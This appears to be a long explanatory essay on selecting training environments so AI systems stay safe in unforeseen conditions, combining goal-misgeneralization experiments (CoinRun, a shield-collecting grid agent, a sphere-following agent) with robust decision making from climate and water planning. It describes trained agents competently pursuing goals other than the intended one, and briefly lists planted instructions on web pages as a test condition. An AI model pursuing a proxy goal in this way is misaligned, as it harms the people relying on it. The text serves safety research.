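# Choosing training environments so that AI systems stay safe in unforeseen conditions

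## Why training conditions matter for safety

An AI system that learns from experience is trained in one set of situations, and people then use it in others that its developers cannot list in advance. Planners who prepare coastlines and water systems for climate change face a similar difficulty, because experts disagree about how likely each future climate is. These planners have developed ways to test a plan against many plausible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Two of these methods, robust decision making and exploratory modelling, apply at least partly to AI, with the trained system as the plan and the situations it might encounter as the futures.

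### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known case of training situations going wrong comes from the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built the game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well an agent handles levels it has never seen, so a program can generate as many new levels as needed.

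In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, to train agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there competently. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and ran the agents with no further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

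The reward had been correct throughout. In every training level, getting to the coin and getting to the right-hand end required the same moves, so a policy that heads for the coin would earn the same reward as one that heads for the end. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall, so "keep moving right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

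Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more often, and larger shares helped more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this as preventing the failure, but Langosco and colleagues, who ran the experiment, wrote only that goal generalisation was "greatly improved". The results also don't establish 2% as a general threshold. The CoinRun experiment included no smaller shares, and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own three maze tasks, ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in two tasks and about 1% in the third.

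A test score can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal. In a replication using *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignores the screen and cycles at random through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from dodging monsters and lava. When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

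The experiment is dated by the standards of 2026. The agents were small networks, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the ambiguity that produced the failure does not depend on network size, and the experiment is still the simplest demonstration of it.

### Environments, policies and distributions

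Each CoinRun level is an *environment*, one fully specified setting in which a trained system acts. For a self-driving car, an environment might be a road scene. For a language model, it might be a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) together with some tools and a user's request. The symbol θ denotes a single environment, and the *environment space*, Θ, is the set of all environments that the chosen parameters can describe. The choice of parameters therefore determines which environments Θ leaves out. For example, if a level generator has no setting for the coin's position, Θ contains no levels with the coin elsewhere.

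A *policy*, π, is the trained system viewed as a rule that turns observations into actions. The *training distribution* is how often each environment appears in training. Levels with a moved coin never appeared in training in the first CoinRun experiment, and they made up 2% of training levels in the later one. *Deployment conditions* are the environments the system meets in real use, and their frequencies are partly or wholly unknown.

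Sometimes a system's own actions create conditions it rarely met in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world where it gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and where a shield destroys any monster that runs into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because it had experienced the world without monsters. Shah and colleagues varied the episode length to produce the failure, but a developer who picked 25 steps for convenience could easily overlook that episode length is a training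 condition.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can do badly in a new environment through a failure of competence, meaning that it stops being good at anything. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view of the screen they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) recounts a more serious example from medicine, in which a system that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye scans for diabetic retinopathy could not grade many of the images from a field study in Thailand, where the lighting was poor.

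In *goal misgeneralisation*, by contrast, the policy stays competent in the new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two failures by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they check by asking whether a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. They count a system as pursuing another goal if that goal describes its behaviour well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally.

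One of their examples shows why an agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal can be more harmful than one that loses its capabilities. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a world where an expert bot always showed the way. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could see its own score. It ended well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random would usually score 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that incompetence causes accidents, while a capable policy with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states.

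I would not want the ranking read as a law, since a car that loses its competence at speed can kill people.

The distinction still affects what developers should work on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relay the concern that techniques could make outcomes worse if they help a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions but don't help its goal do the same.

A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows how general the CoinRun problem is. The paper calls training conditions ambiguous between two goals when both goals have exactly the same optimal policies in all of those conditions. Suppose that, somewhere outside such conditions, pursuing the second goal leads to very poor results by the standard of the first. If the training method doesn't favour any of the policies that are optimal in training over the others, it may produce a system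 that pursues the second goal there. The proof doesn't give a probability for this outcome. Real training methods do favour some policies over others, and this could help produce the intended goal. In CoinRun, training favoured running right, perhaps because that was easier to learn.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data distinguishes that goal from the right one. In the monster world, the agent ate some apples in training and never earned a point for a shield, but this was too little evidence to settle which goal it should learn.

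### Averages need probabilities

Standard training looks for a policy with a high average score. Write V(π; θ) for the score that policy π can expect in environment θ, and Λ(θ) for the frequency of that environment. The average is then

V(π; Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) · V(π; θ),

with the sum running over all environments in Θ. Developers care about this average under the deployment frequencies, but training can only use the frequencies they put in.

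Suppose a hypothetical policy A always runs right, and gets the coin in 95% of levels where the coin is at the end and 59% of levels where it is elsewhere. Policy B looks for the coin but takes more risks on the way, and gets it in 90% of both kinds of level. If the coin is away from the end in a share p of deployment levels, A averages 95 − 36p per cent and B averages 90, so A does better only when p is below about 14%. Someone with good records of real use could estimate p. Without those records, we can't tell which policy has the higher average, and more training on the old levels won't help.

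In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. *Deep uncertainty* goes further. The DMDU Society, an association of people who work on decisions under deep uncertainty, defines it as a situation in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or which consequences matter and how much. All three problems come up in AI. A driving simulator may get pedestrians' behaviour wrong, nobody knows how often users will make some unusual request, and people differ over how to weigh a harmful answer against an unhelpful one.

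The forecasts for the Channel Tunnel show how omitting a variable can lead to bad predictions. Most of them left out competition from low-cost airlines, and twenty years after the tunnel opened it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. More accurate probabilities for the variables already in those models would not have corrected the omission.

Under deep uncertainty, developers can still usually name many of the things that might vary and give plausible ranges for them. They can then build an *ensemble*, a finite set of environments chosen for variety rather than likelihood, and test a policy in each. They can also compare policies without averaging their results across environments, for instance by regret, the gap between the best achievable result in an environment and the policy's result there.

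### Three meanings of "coverage"

People who test systems this way use the word "coverage" for three different things, and confusing them can make a weak result look strong.

In work on automated driving, coverage usually means *ensemble coverage*, which is how much of the space of plausible conditions a set of scenarios reaches. *SCOUT* (2025) defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards in the domain where the system is meant to operate. Any coverage percentage depends on someone's list of what can vary. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports an experiment with over 200,000 driving scenarios in ten categories, in which 100% coverage was achievable under certain conditions, but leaves the completeness of the data as a question for future research. The 100,000 original CoinRun levels covered terrain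 very well but did not vary the coin's position.

In scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description of the conditions in which a strategy fails. The description is typically a box, meaning a range for each of a few parameters. Its coverage, here called *box coverage*, is the share of all failures that are inside the box, and its *density* is the share of cases inside the box that are failures. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package for exploratory modelling, gives an example with 882 simulated cases, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 1.0 and its box coverage is 45/89, or about 0.51. If the 89 were failures, nearly half of them would be outside the box. The box holds only about 5% of all the cases, so mistaking 0.51 for ensemble coverage would overstate ensemble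 coverage by a factor of ten.

In statistics, a method for computing intervals has 95% coverage if 95% of the intervals it produces over many repeated samples contain the true value. *Confidence level* is the less ambiguous term. The replication by Armstrong and colleagues scored 59.13% on 50,000 levels, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 58.7% to 59.6%. This is a precise estimate for levels from the same generator, but it doesn't measure performance on levels with different image contrast or with two coins.

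### What to train on, and what a pass means

Developers have to choose which conditions to train on without knowing how often each will occur in deployment. Using many conditions is not enough, as training on 100,000 CoinRun levels showed, and neither is varying only what is easy to vary. The same problem has appeared in language models, where safety training on chat alone has failed to carry over to tasks that involve tools.

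People choosing training environments also have to decide what they can conclude when a system passes a safety test, because results can depend on the test conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the measured safety of language models can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. In cybersecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results from tests where a model can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to settings where attackers cannot see the code.

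Freiesleben and Grote argue that it makes little sense to call a system robust without saying what stays stable, under which changes, and within what tolerance. For the first CoinRun agents, a fair claim would have been that they reach the coin in most levels, whatever the terrain, as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. Testing them on a million more levels from the training generator would have given a more precise estimate of their score, but the claim would still have needed the condition about the coin's position.

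## How robust decision making works in climate adaptation

In robust decision making (RDM), analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, look for the assumptions that make it fail, and try to improve the plan. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, published the first examples in the 1990s and settled on the name in 2003. Many applications since then have been in water management and climate policy.

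### Starting from a plan

In conventional decision analysis, experts first agree on how likely each outcome is, and analysts then rank the available plans by their average results. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and think it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, the parties may argue about projections and never get to solutions, or they may settle on one projection and pick a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

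In RDM, analysts start with a proposed plan, find the futures in which it fails, and ask what people would have to believe about the future to prefer a different plan.

A debate over terrorism insurance shows how much the order can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and members wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts let that payment range from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, varied 16 other parameters, and found that the guarantee saved money over a wide range of assumptions. Only two of the 17 parameters mattered much, and the agencies had fixed one of them at an extreme value.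 According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other value would have reversed the agencies' answer.

Analysts can still use probabilities in RDM. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, point out that anyone who has a probability distribution can use it to weight the finished runs and calculate averages. By then, the analysts know which probabilities affect the choice and can ignore the others.

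The practice of looking for a plan's weak points comes partly from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners identify a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, which are those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. The coin's position was such an assumption for the first CoinRun agents.

### Two uses for a model

RDM depends on running models that nobody trusts to predict, which can sound contradictory. RAND staff argued about this in 1982, when a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands to fight Argentina. The forces on both sides were known and the voyage left plenty of time for analysis, so sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for "insight". The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the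 models' predictions.

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two uses of models. A *consolidative* model combines everything known about a system. Once people have validated it against the real system, they can use it as a substitute, as engineers often do. People use an *exploratory* model to work out what follows from many sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as correct. This is useful when data are missing, theories conflict, or the future is too uncertain to validate a single model.

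*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) argued that a run of an exploratory model is a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself. Such runs can still support a decision if they form part of an argument. For example, if a plan does badly even under the assumptions most favourable to it, planners can reject it without knowing which assumptions are true. But nobody can try every plausible model, and people have to establish outside the model whether a result is relevant to the real problem.

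Bankes also thought that realism could make a model less useful. He describes a fictional combat simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. It takes so long to set up that its owners can run only a few cases. They would learn more from a cruder model about how their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

### The five steps

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), a chapter of *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (Mearns, Forest and colleagues, 2025), describes the current method in five steps: framing the decision, running strategies in many futures, finding where the strategies fail, comparing trade-offs, and designing new strategies and futures. Analysts often move back and forth between them. A future corresponds to an environment θ, and a strategy to a policy π.

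In the framing step, the parties to the decision fill in a table called XLRM, which lists the uncertainties outside the planners' control (X), the actions they can take, or levers (L), the relationships that connect actions to results (R), and the measures of success (M). The entries for the two larger studies described below are as follows.

| | Tax and subsidy study | Colorado River Basin Study |
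|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | 30 model parameters, such as how fast clean technology gets cheaper | River flow, water demand, how managers operate the reservoirs |
| L: levers | A carbon tax and a technology subsidy | Conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and others |
| R: relationships | A simulation of how producers adopt new technology, linked to economic growth | A month-by-month simulation of the river and its reservoirs |
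| M: measures | World economic output, greenhouse gas emissions | Water deliveries, the level of Lake Mead, cost and others |

A smaller example shows the other four steps. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that didn't account for climate change. RAND helped the agency revisit it in 2007. For the second step, the analysts ran the plan in 200 cases that combined different assumptions about climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's own ability to deliver. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Since the 200 cases sample a range of assumptions, this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

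In the third step, a statistical search for what the failures had in common identified three of six uncertain factors. The plan was vulnerable to high costs only when precipitation fell by 10% or more, the share of it reaching the aquifers fell by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported supplies more severely than expected, all at the same time.

The analysts then designed and compared alternatives. One kept the same plan but added a check every five years and a response if supply was falling behind demand. This cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures, but each addition made the plan harder to carry out. The agency chose a middle option that failed in 25 cases and included more recycling and more water stored for dry years.

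### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The study that RAND's researchers most often use to explain RDM is about cutting emissions rather than adapting to climate change. Economic theory suggests that if markets otherwise work well, a carbon tax is the most efficient way to cut emissions, and subsidies for clean technology waste money. But sales of a new technology can stall, because its price may fall only after many people have bought it, and buyers may wait to hear from others how well it works. A subsidy for early adopters could then be worth its cost. Robalino and Lempert examined under what conditions governments should add a subsidy to a tax.

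They built a model populated by simulated producers, each of which repeatedly chooses between high-, medium- and low-emission energy technologies. The producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much risk they will accept. They learn about a new technology by asking other producers that have used it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it. Climate damage removes a share of economic output equal to

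κ₀ · (C / 280)^κ₁,

where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air in parts per million, 280 is the pre-industrial level, and κ₀ and κ₁ set how severe the damage is.

The model had 30 uncertain parameters. The researchers took a plausible range for each one from the economics literature and kept only the combinations that reproduced the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy technologies' market shares. They also ruled out futures in which new technology spread faster than it ever had before. A huge number of combinations still passed, so they searched for a manageable set of futures that met all the constraints and was as diverse as possible. They did this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates.

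The result was an ensemble of 1,611 futures. According to Lempert's chapter, all of them reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. Fifty years of data were not enough to distinguish between these futures, much as the original CoinRun levels were not enough to distinguish between the two possible goals.

The researchers then tested four strategies in each future: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both combined. They gave the tax and the subsidy rules for changing over time. The tax would rise at a fixed annual rate, within limits, and drop back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end for good once the technology had either won a large enough share of the market or clearly failed to. For each strategy s in each future f, they calculated the regret

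R(s, f) = max Y(s′, f) − Y(s, f),

where Y is the present value of world economic output and the maximum is over the four strategies s′. This is regret relative to a menu. A strategy can have zero regret in a future where all four do badly.

"Taxes only" and "combined" consistently beat the other two strategies, so the rest of the analysis compared only the first two. The researchers identified the five parameters most strongly correlated with mid-century emissions. Four of them affect whether the market gets stuck: how much costs fall with adoption, how fast producers learn from each other, how averse they are to risk, and how they weigh price against performance. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The researchers plotted regret against each of the ten pairs of these parameters, and all the plots showed a similar pattern. Taxes alone did best where markets were unlikely to get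 stuck and climate damage was small. The combined strategy did best elsewhere, and it lost by relatively little where taxes alone did better.

Robalino and Lempert calculate that policymakers should prefer the combined strategy if they believe there is at least roughly a one-in-three chance that these market problems are important. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is above a third. This threshold serves the same purpose as the 14% threshold for the two hypothetical CoinRun policies. The study also found no case in which subsidies alone were a viable response to climate change.

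### The search for counterexamples

By Lempert's count, these conclusions rested on six of the 30 dimensions of uncertainty. The researchers had selected the important parameters by their effect on emissions but compared strategies by economic output, so a parameter with little effect on emissions could still have changed which strategy performed best. They therefore used a genetic algorithm to search the dimensions they had not examined for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusions. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

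Finding no counterexample this way is better evidence than finding none in the same number of random runs, because the search was aiming for failures. It makes the result less likely to depend on where the researchers happened to set the other parameters. But a genetic algorithm can miss a small region of failures or get stuck in the wrong part of the space, so this isn't a proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably the search finds a counterexample when there is one, which Lempert does not estimate. One way to estimate this would be to plant a known counterexample and see whether the algorithm finds it.

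The search was also limited to conditions the model could represent. For instance, Robalino and Lempert did not model how taxes and subsidies affect the invention of new technology, so no setting of the 30 parameters could have shown whether those effects change the answer.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the south-western United States, and Mexico also has a share of its water. In 2010 the seven states of the basin and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began to study whether the river could meet the states' needs up to 2060. David Groves and colleagues at RAND worked with them on the RDM analysis. RAND's online guide for water managers, *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, uses the study as its first example.

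The study combined many possible sequences of river flow, drawn from historical and prehistoric records and from climate models, with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the reservoirs. This gave 23,508 futures. The team ran the Bureau's existing river model for each one and focused on two goals. The upper states had to pass at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year downstream, averaged over ten years, and Lake Mead had to stay above 1,000 feet.

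Under current management, the system missed these goals in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. For comparison, the states and Mexico together have rights to 16.5 million. The climate projections that led to such flows were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, with precipitation below 105% of the historical average. So the lower states could run short even if precipitation rose slightly.

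The participants then put together four portfolios of measures. One aimed at a reliable supply and another at environmental benefits. The third combined all the measures in these two, and the fourth included only those they shared. In each run, a simulated manager watched the reservoirs and the river, and added the portfolio's next measure when conditions got bad enough. In the futures with declining supply, the reliability and combined portfolios did best at keeping Lake Mead from falling critically low, and cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio was somewhat less effective at this but cost $4.75–5.25 billion.

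The parties didn't have to agree on a climate forecast to see which measures would help in most futures, and work on those measures has gone ahead in the basin. But no portfolio of measures was enough in every future. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River* estimates that even aggressive measures could reduce vulnerability by only perhaps 50%. In a 2015 follow-on analysis, Bloom concluded that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is about 30%, the measures in the study will probably fall short, and the basin will need bigger changes such as water markets.

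Running thousands of futures instead of the usual handful of scenarios makes it easier to find the thresholds at which a plan starts to fail. A later study of the Pecos River in New Mexico used just five scenarios. Its results were easy to understand, but RAND notes that such thresholds are hard to find with so few. Five scenarios would probably not have produced the figures of 15 and 13 million acre-feet.

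### Criticisms

RDM can only find the failures that its framing allows. In a footnote to the tax and subsidy study, Robalino and Lempert mention that their earlier work tied climate damage to each year's emissions instead of to the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, and that this made the combined strategy look less good. This apparently technical choice belongs to the R in XLRM, so varying the 30 parameters would not have revealed that it mattered. The Colorado study has the same limitation, since all 23,508 futures went through one river model and an error in that model could affect every one of them.

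*Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that testing a few strategies chosen in advance can miss important trade-offs in complicated systems. Many analysts now use optimisation algorithms to search for strategies as well as for futures. This helps them find strategies to test, but people still have to choose the measures of success, including the rule for combining results across futures. Different rules can rank the same strategies differently. Repeating the five steps gives people a chance to correct a bad framing, but it is an open question whether groups that start from different framings would reach the same answer.

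I think this is the most serious criticism, because a very large number of runs can make an analysis look more complete than it is. But the criticism also applies to conventional analysis. The terrorism insurance case shows that a single forecast can hide a bad assumption just as easily.

A second criticism is cost. RDM needs a model that runs quickly enough for thousands of cases, and many organisations can't afford to build one. The Colorado team could use the Bureau's. Software for the rest of the work is easier to find. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 tools, none of which requires advanced programming skills. Three of them, including the EMA Workbench, support every part of the analysis from generating strategies to finding vulnerabilities. But the review describes practical uptake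 as limited, partly because guidance is scattered, and it found few detailed technical guides. Large problems also remain difficult, since even 12 decisions with ten options each produce a trillion possible strategies.

There is also little evidence that RDM leads to better outcomes. The fall from 120 failures to 25 was calculated in a model. Researchers have tested some of RDM's tools and visualisations in laboratory and field experiments, but most accounts of its benefits come from people who developed the method and worked on the projects. Lempert and colleagues report that RDM helped the Inland Empire agency build consensus, even among people who doubted climate change, and that it contributed significantly to the insurance debate. Both claims may well be true, but neither account includes a comparison with a similar decision made without RDM.

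Better evidence would be hard to get. A plan for 2060 takes decades to play out, and it can be tested in only one future, where a good plan may fail and a poor one may succeed by luck. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) notes that the Colorado basin's drought has been unexpectedly long and severe. That fits the study's concern with long dry spells, but it can't show whether the basin is better prepared than it would have been after a conventional study. AI developers could, in principle, get better evidence by training one system on an ensemble chosen with these methods and another on an ordinary training distribution, then comparing the two in thousands of environments that neither has seen.

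## From plausible futures to an ensemble of training environments

Before developers can compare a training ensemble with an ordinary training distribution, they have to decide what counts as a future, a plan and a failure when the plan is a trained system. The XLRM table from robust decision making can help. The uncertainties (X) are the deployment conditions. The levers (L) are the training distribution and the training method. The relationships (R) are the training run, which turns those choices into a policy, and the simulator where the policy acts. The measures (M) are safety outcomes.

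| | In CoinRun | Is the correspondence published? |
|---|---|---|
| X: deployment conditions | Terrain, position of the coin, image contrast | Yes |
| L: training distribution and method | Share of training levels with a moved coin, learning algorithm | Only for reservoir policies |
| R: training run plus simulator | 200 million time steps of training, then the game itself | Only for reservoir policies |
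| M: safety outcomes | Share of levels in which the agent gets the coin | No |

No published study appears to apply the whole table to AI training, so the full mapping is a proposal. Parts of it have precedents in machine learning. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes θ for the free parameters of an environment and uses decision theory to analyse methods that aim for success across a space of tasks rather than under one set of frequencies. Other work is similar only in wording. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the RDM literature but is about policy, not training. Amini (2022), in *End-to-end Learning for Robust Decision Making*, is about training but uses "robust decision making" in its everyday sense, for autonomous systems that cope with unfamiliar situations.

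Unlike planners, who choose a strategy directly, developers choose a training recipe, which then produces a policy. The same recipe can produce different policies from different random starting points, so a fair trial of one training distribution takes several runs.

### A precedent from reservoir management

The closest precedent is a study of three large reservoirs in northern California. In *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) treated designing a reservoir policy as training and analysing its robustness as testing. An optimisation algorithm set 34 numbers in the reservoirs' operating rules, such as how far to cut releases in a dry year. The researchers put 50 of their 97 climate scenarios in a training pool and kept the other 47 for testing.

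They also calculated each scenario's *baseline regret*, which is how much better the reservoirs could have done if the operators had known the future instead of following the current rules. Thirteen of the 50 training scenarios had high baseline regret. Across the 47 test scenarios, policies trained on those 13 did better than policies trained on the other 37, and no worse than policies trained on all 50. Training on the 13 took 9,733 computing hours, including the regret calculations, compared with 24,500 for all 50.

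This result comes from one river system, and a test with 47 scenarios could miss a modest difference between the 13 and the 50. Still, it is direct evidence that the choice of training conditions can matter more than their number. In the other direction, *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (2023) proposes reinforcement learning as a tool for environmental managers.

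### Where the analogy strains

A plan written by people stays the same when analysts run it in another scenario. A trained policy, however, is fitted to its training environments, so it may do well in them because it has memorized them. Planners face the same problem when they use an algorithm to produce the plan. *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search* notes that reservoir policies produced this way tend to fit the particular sequence of floods and droughts in their training data, and borrows remedies from machine learning.

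Developers therefore need three separate ensembles. The policy learns from the *training ensemble*. Developers use the *development ensemble* to compare methods, adjust settings and decide when to stop. They use the *held-out ensemble* once, for the final test.

The development ensemble can't also serve as the final test, because choosing the policy with the best result partly selects for luck. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 5% of environments, and a developer tests each policy on 200 environments. If the failures are independent, the lowest measured failure rate among the 20 will average about 2.4%. A developer who reported that figure would understate the policy's true failure rate by about half.

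The reservoir study shows how easily a test set can be used both to select policies and to evaluate them. Before scoring their policies, Cohen and colleagues dropped any that failed to beat the current rules in every test scenario. This is reasonable for comparing training sets, but because the test scenarios helped select the surviving policies, estimating how well one of them would do in new scenarios would require a fresh ensemble.

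The three ensembles can also be less independent than they look. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a training scenario and a test scenario may share a climate model, since their 97 scenarios came from 31 models. Game levels from one generator are related in the same way. Amini's thesis proposes synthetic edge cases for both training and evaluation, but if one simulator supplies both, its errors won't show up in the test results. Holding out whole generators, or whole ranges of a parameter, makes the final test more demanding.

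RDM and AI also differ in how much computing it takes to try one more strategy. In RDM, it usually means running the model again, while in AI it may mean another training run. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun, and trained agents for about 24 hours of graphics-processor time per run. At that rate, comparing ten training distributions on all 16 games, with four runs each, would take 15,360 hours. Testing a finished agent is much faster, since the games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. Developers can therefore test thousands of futures but only a few plans. They could try out training distributions on small models first, but Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalise significantly better, so the ranking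 for a small model may not hold for a large one.

Probabilities are also harder to postpone in training than in RDM. RDM analysts can assign them after the runs because a run does not change the plan, and developers can do the same when they test a policy. In training, however, the frequencies shape the policy. If 2% of training levels had a moved coin, developers cannot raise that to 20% without training again. Sampling every environment equally often does not avoid the problem, because equal frequencies are also a choice of Λ.

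Finally, an error in the simulator does more harm in training than in planning. It distorts the analysts' picture of a plan, but in training the policy may also learn to depend on the error.

### Parameters, ranges and constraints

To build an ensemble, developers first list what can vary. For a hypothetical office assistant built on a language model, the list might include how many tools it has, whether its actions can be undone, whether the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and whether a web page it reads contains planted instructions. For ordinary conversations, developers may instead pair each trait on one list with each subject area on another.

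Each parameter then needs a range. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard textbook problem in which a town releases pollution into a lake. The problem has five uncertain parameters, and the range for each comes from earlier studies. For example, the rate at which the lake naturally removes pollution ranges from 0.1 to 0.45.

How widely the test scenarios vary can determine which plan performs best. McPhail and colleagues describe an airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. A developer who tests only short, simple tasks could similarly favour a system that fails on long ones.

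Evidence can narrow the ensemble further, as economic history did in the tax and subsidy study. Procgen's designers tried to make every level solvable, and believe they succeeded for more than 99% of levels in each game. An agent learns little from an unsolvable level, and when it fails one in a test, the fault appears to be the agent's.

Historical constraints are riskier for AI systems than for economies, because people may use a new system in ways that have no record. A sensible rule would be to drop impossible environments and keep merely unprecedented ones, at least for testing.

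Analysts who vary each parameter independently also assume that the parameters are unrelated, but real conditions often change together. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of sampling water conditions for users of the Colorado River. One centres on recent history, one follows climate projections, one follows reconstructions of the distant past, and one spans the other three. Which factors appeared to matter most, and which users appeared most robust, depended on the sampling method.

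McPhail and colleagues found a more reassuring result for the lake. Changing the set of scenarios changed the robustness scores a great deal but had little effect on how the plans ranked. The two findings are compatible, since the lake is a simplified problem with five uncertain inputs and the Colorado study involves hundreds of holders of water rights. A developer can't tell in advance which case a new AI system will resemble. An easy precaution is to score the candidate policies on two differently built ensembles and compare the rankings. McPhail and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Even if the ranking is stable, a failure rate that depends heavily on the ensemble is hard to interpret.

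### Choosing which environments to include

Suppose there are 30 parameters, as in the tax and subsidy study, and each can take three values. That gives 3³⁰ environments, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. A simulator that ran a thousand of them per second would need about 6,500 years to finish. Developers therefore can't cover every environment, but they can aim for a more limited kind of coverage, such as including every pair of values or sampling every region of the space.

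A *grid* includes every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. It works for two or three parameters. With ten values for each of three parameters, a grid already requires 1,000 environments, but still includes only ten values of each parameter.

*Random sampling* draws every value by chance. It is simple and works with any number of parameters, but it leaves gaps. A set of 300 random draws will miss a region that fills 1% of the space about 5% of the time.

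*Latin hypercube sampling* removes the gaps along each parameter. To choose 100 environments, it cuts every parameter's range into 100 slices and uses each slice exactly once. Independent random draws would reach only about 63 of a parameter's 100 slices. The method guarantees this coverage for each parameter separately, but not which combinations of values appear.

*Pairwise sampling* makes sure that every pair of values appears together somewhere. Thirty parameters form 435 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 3,915 combinations to include. One environment contains 435 of them. In 71 random environments, the expected number of missing combinations is

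3,915 × (8/9)⁷¹ ≈ 0.9.

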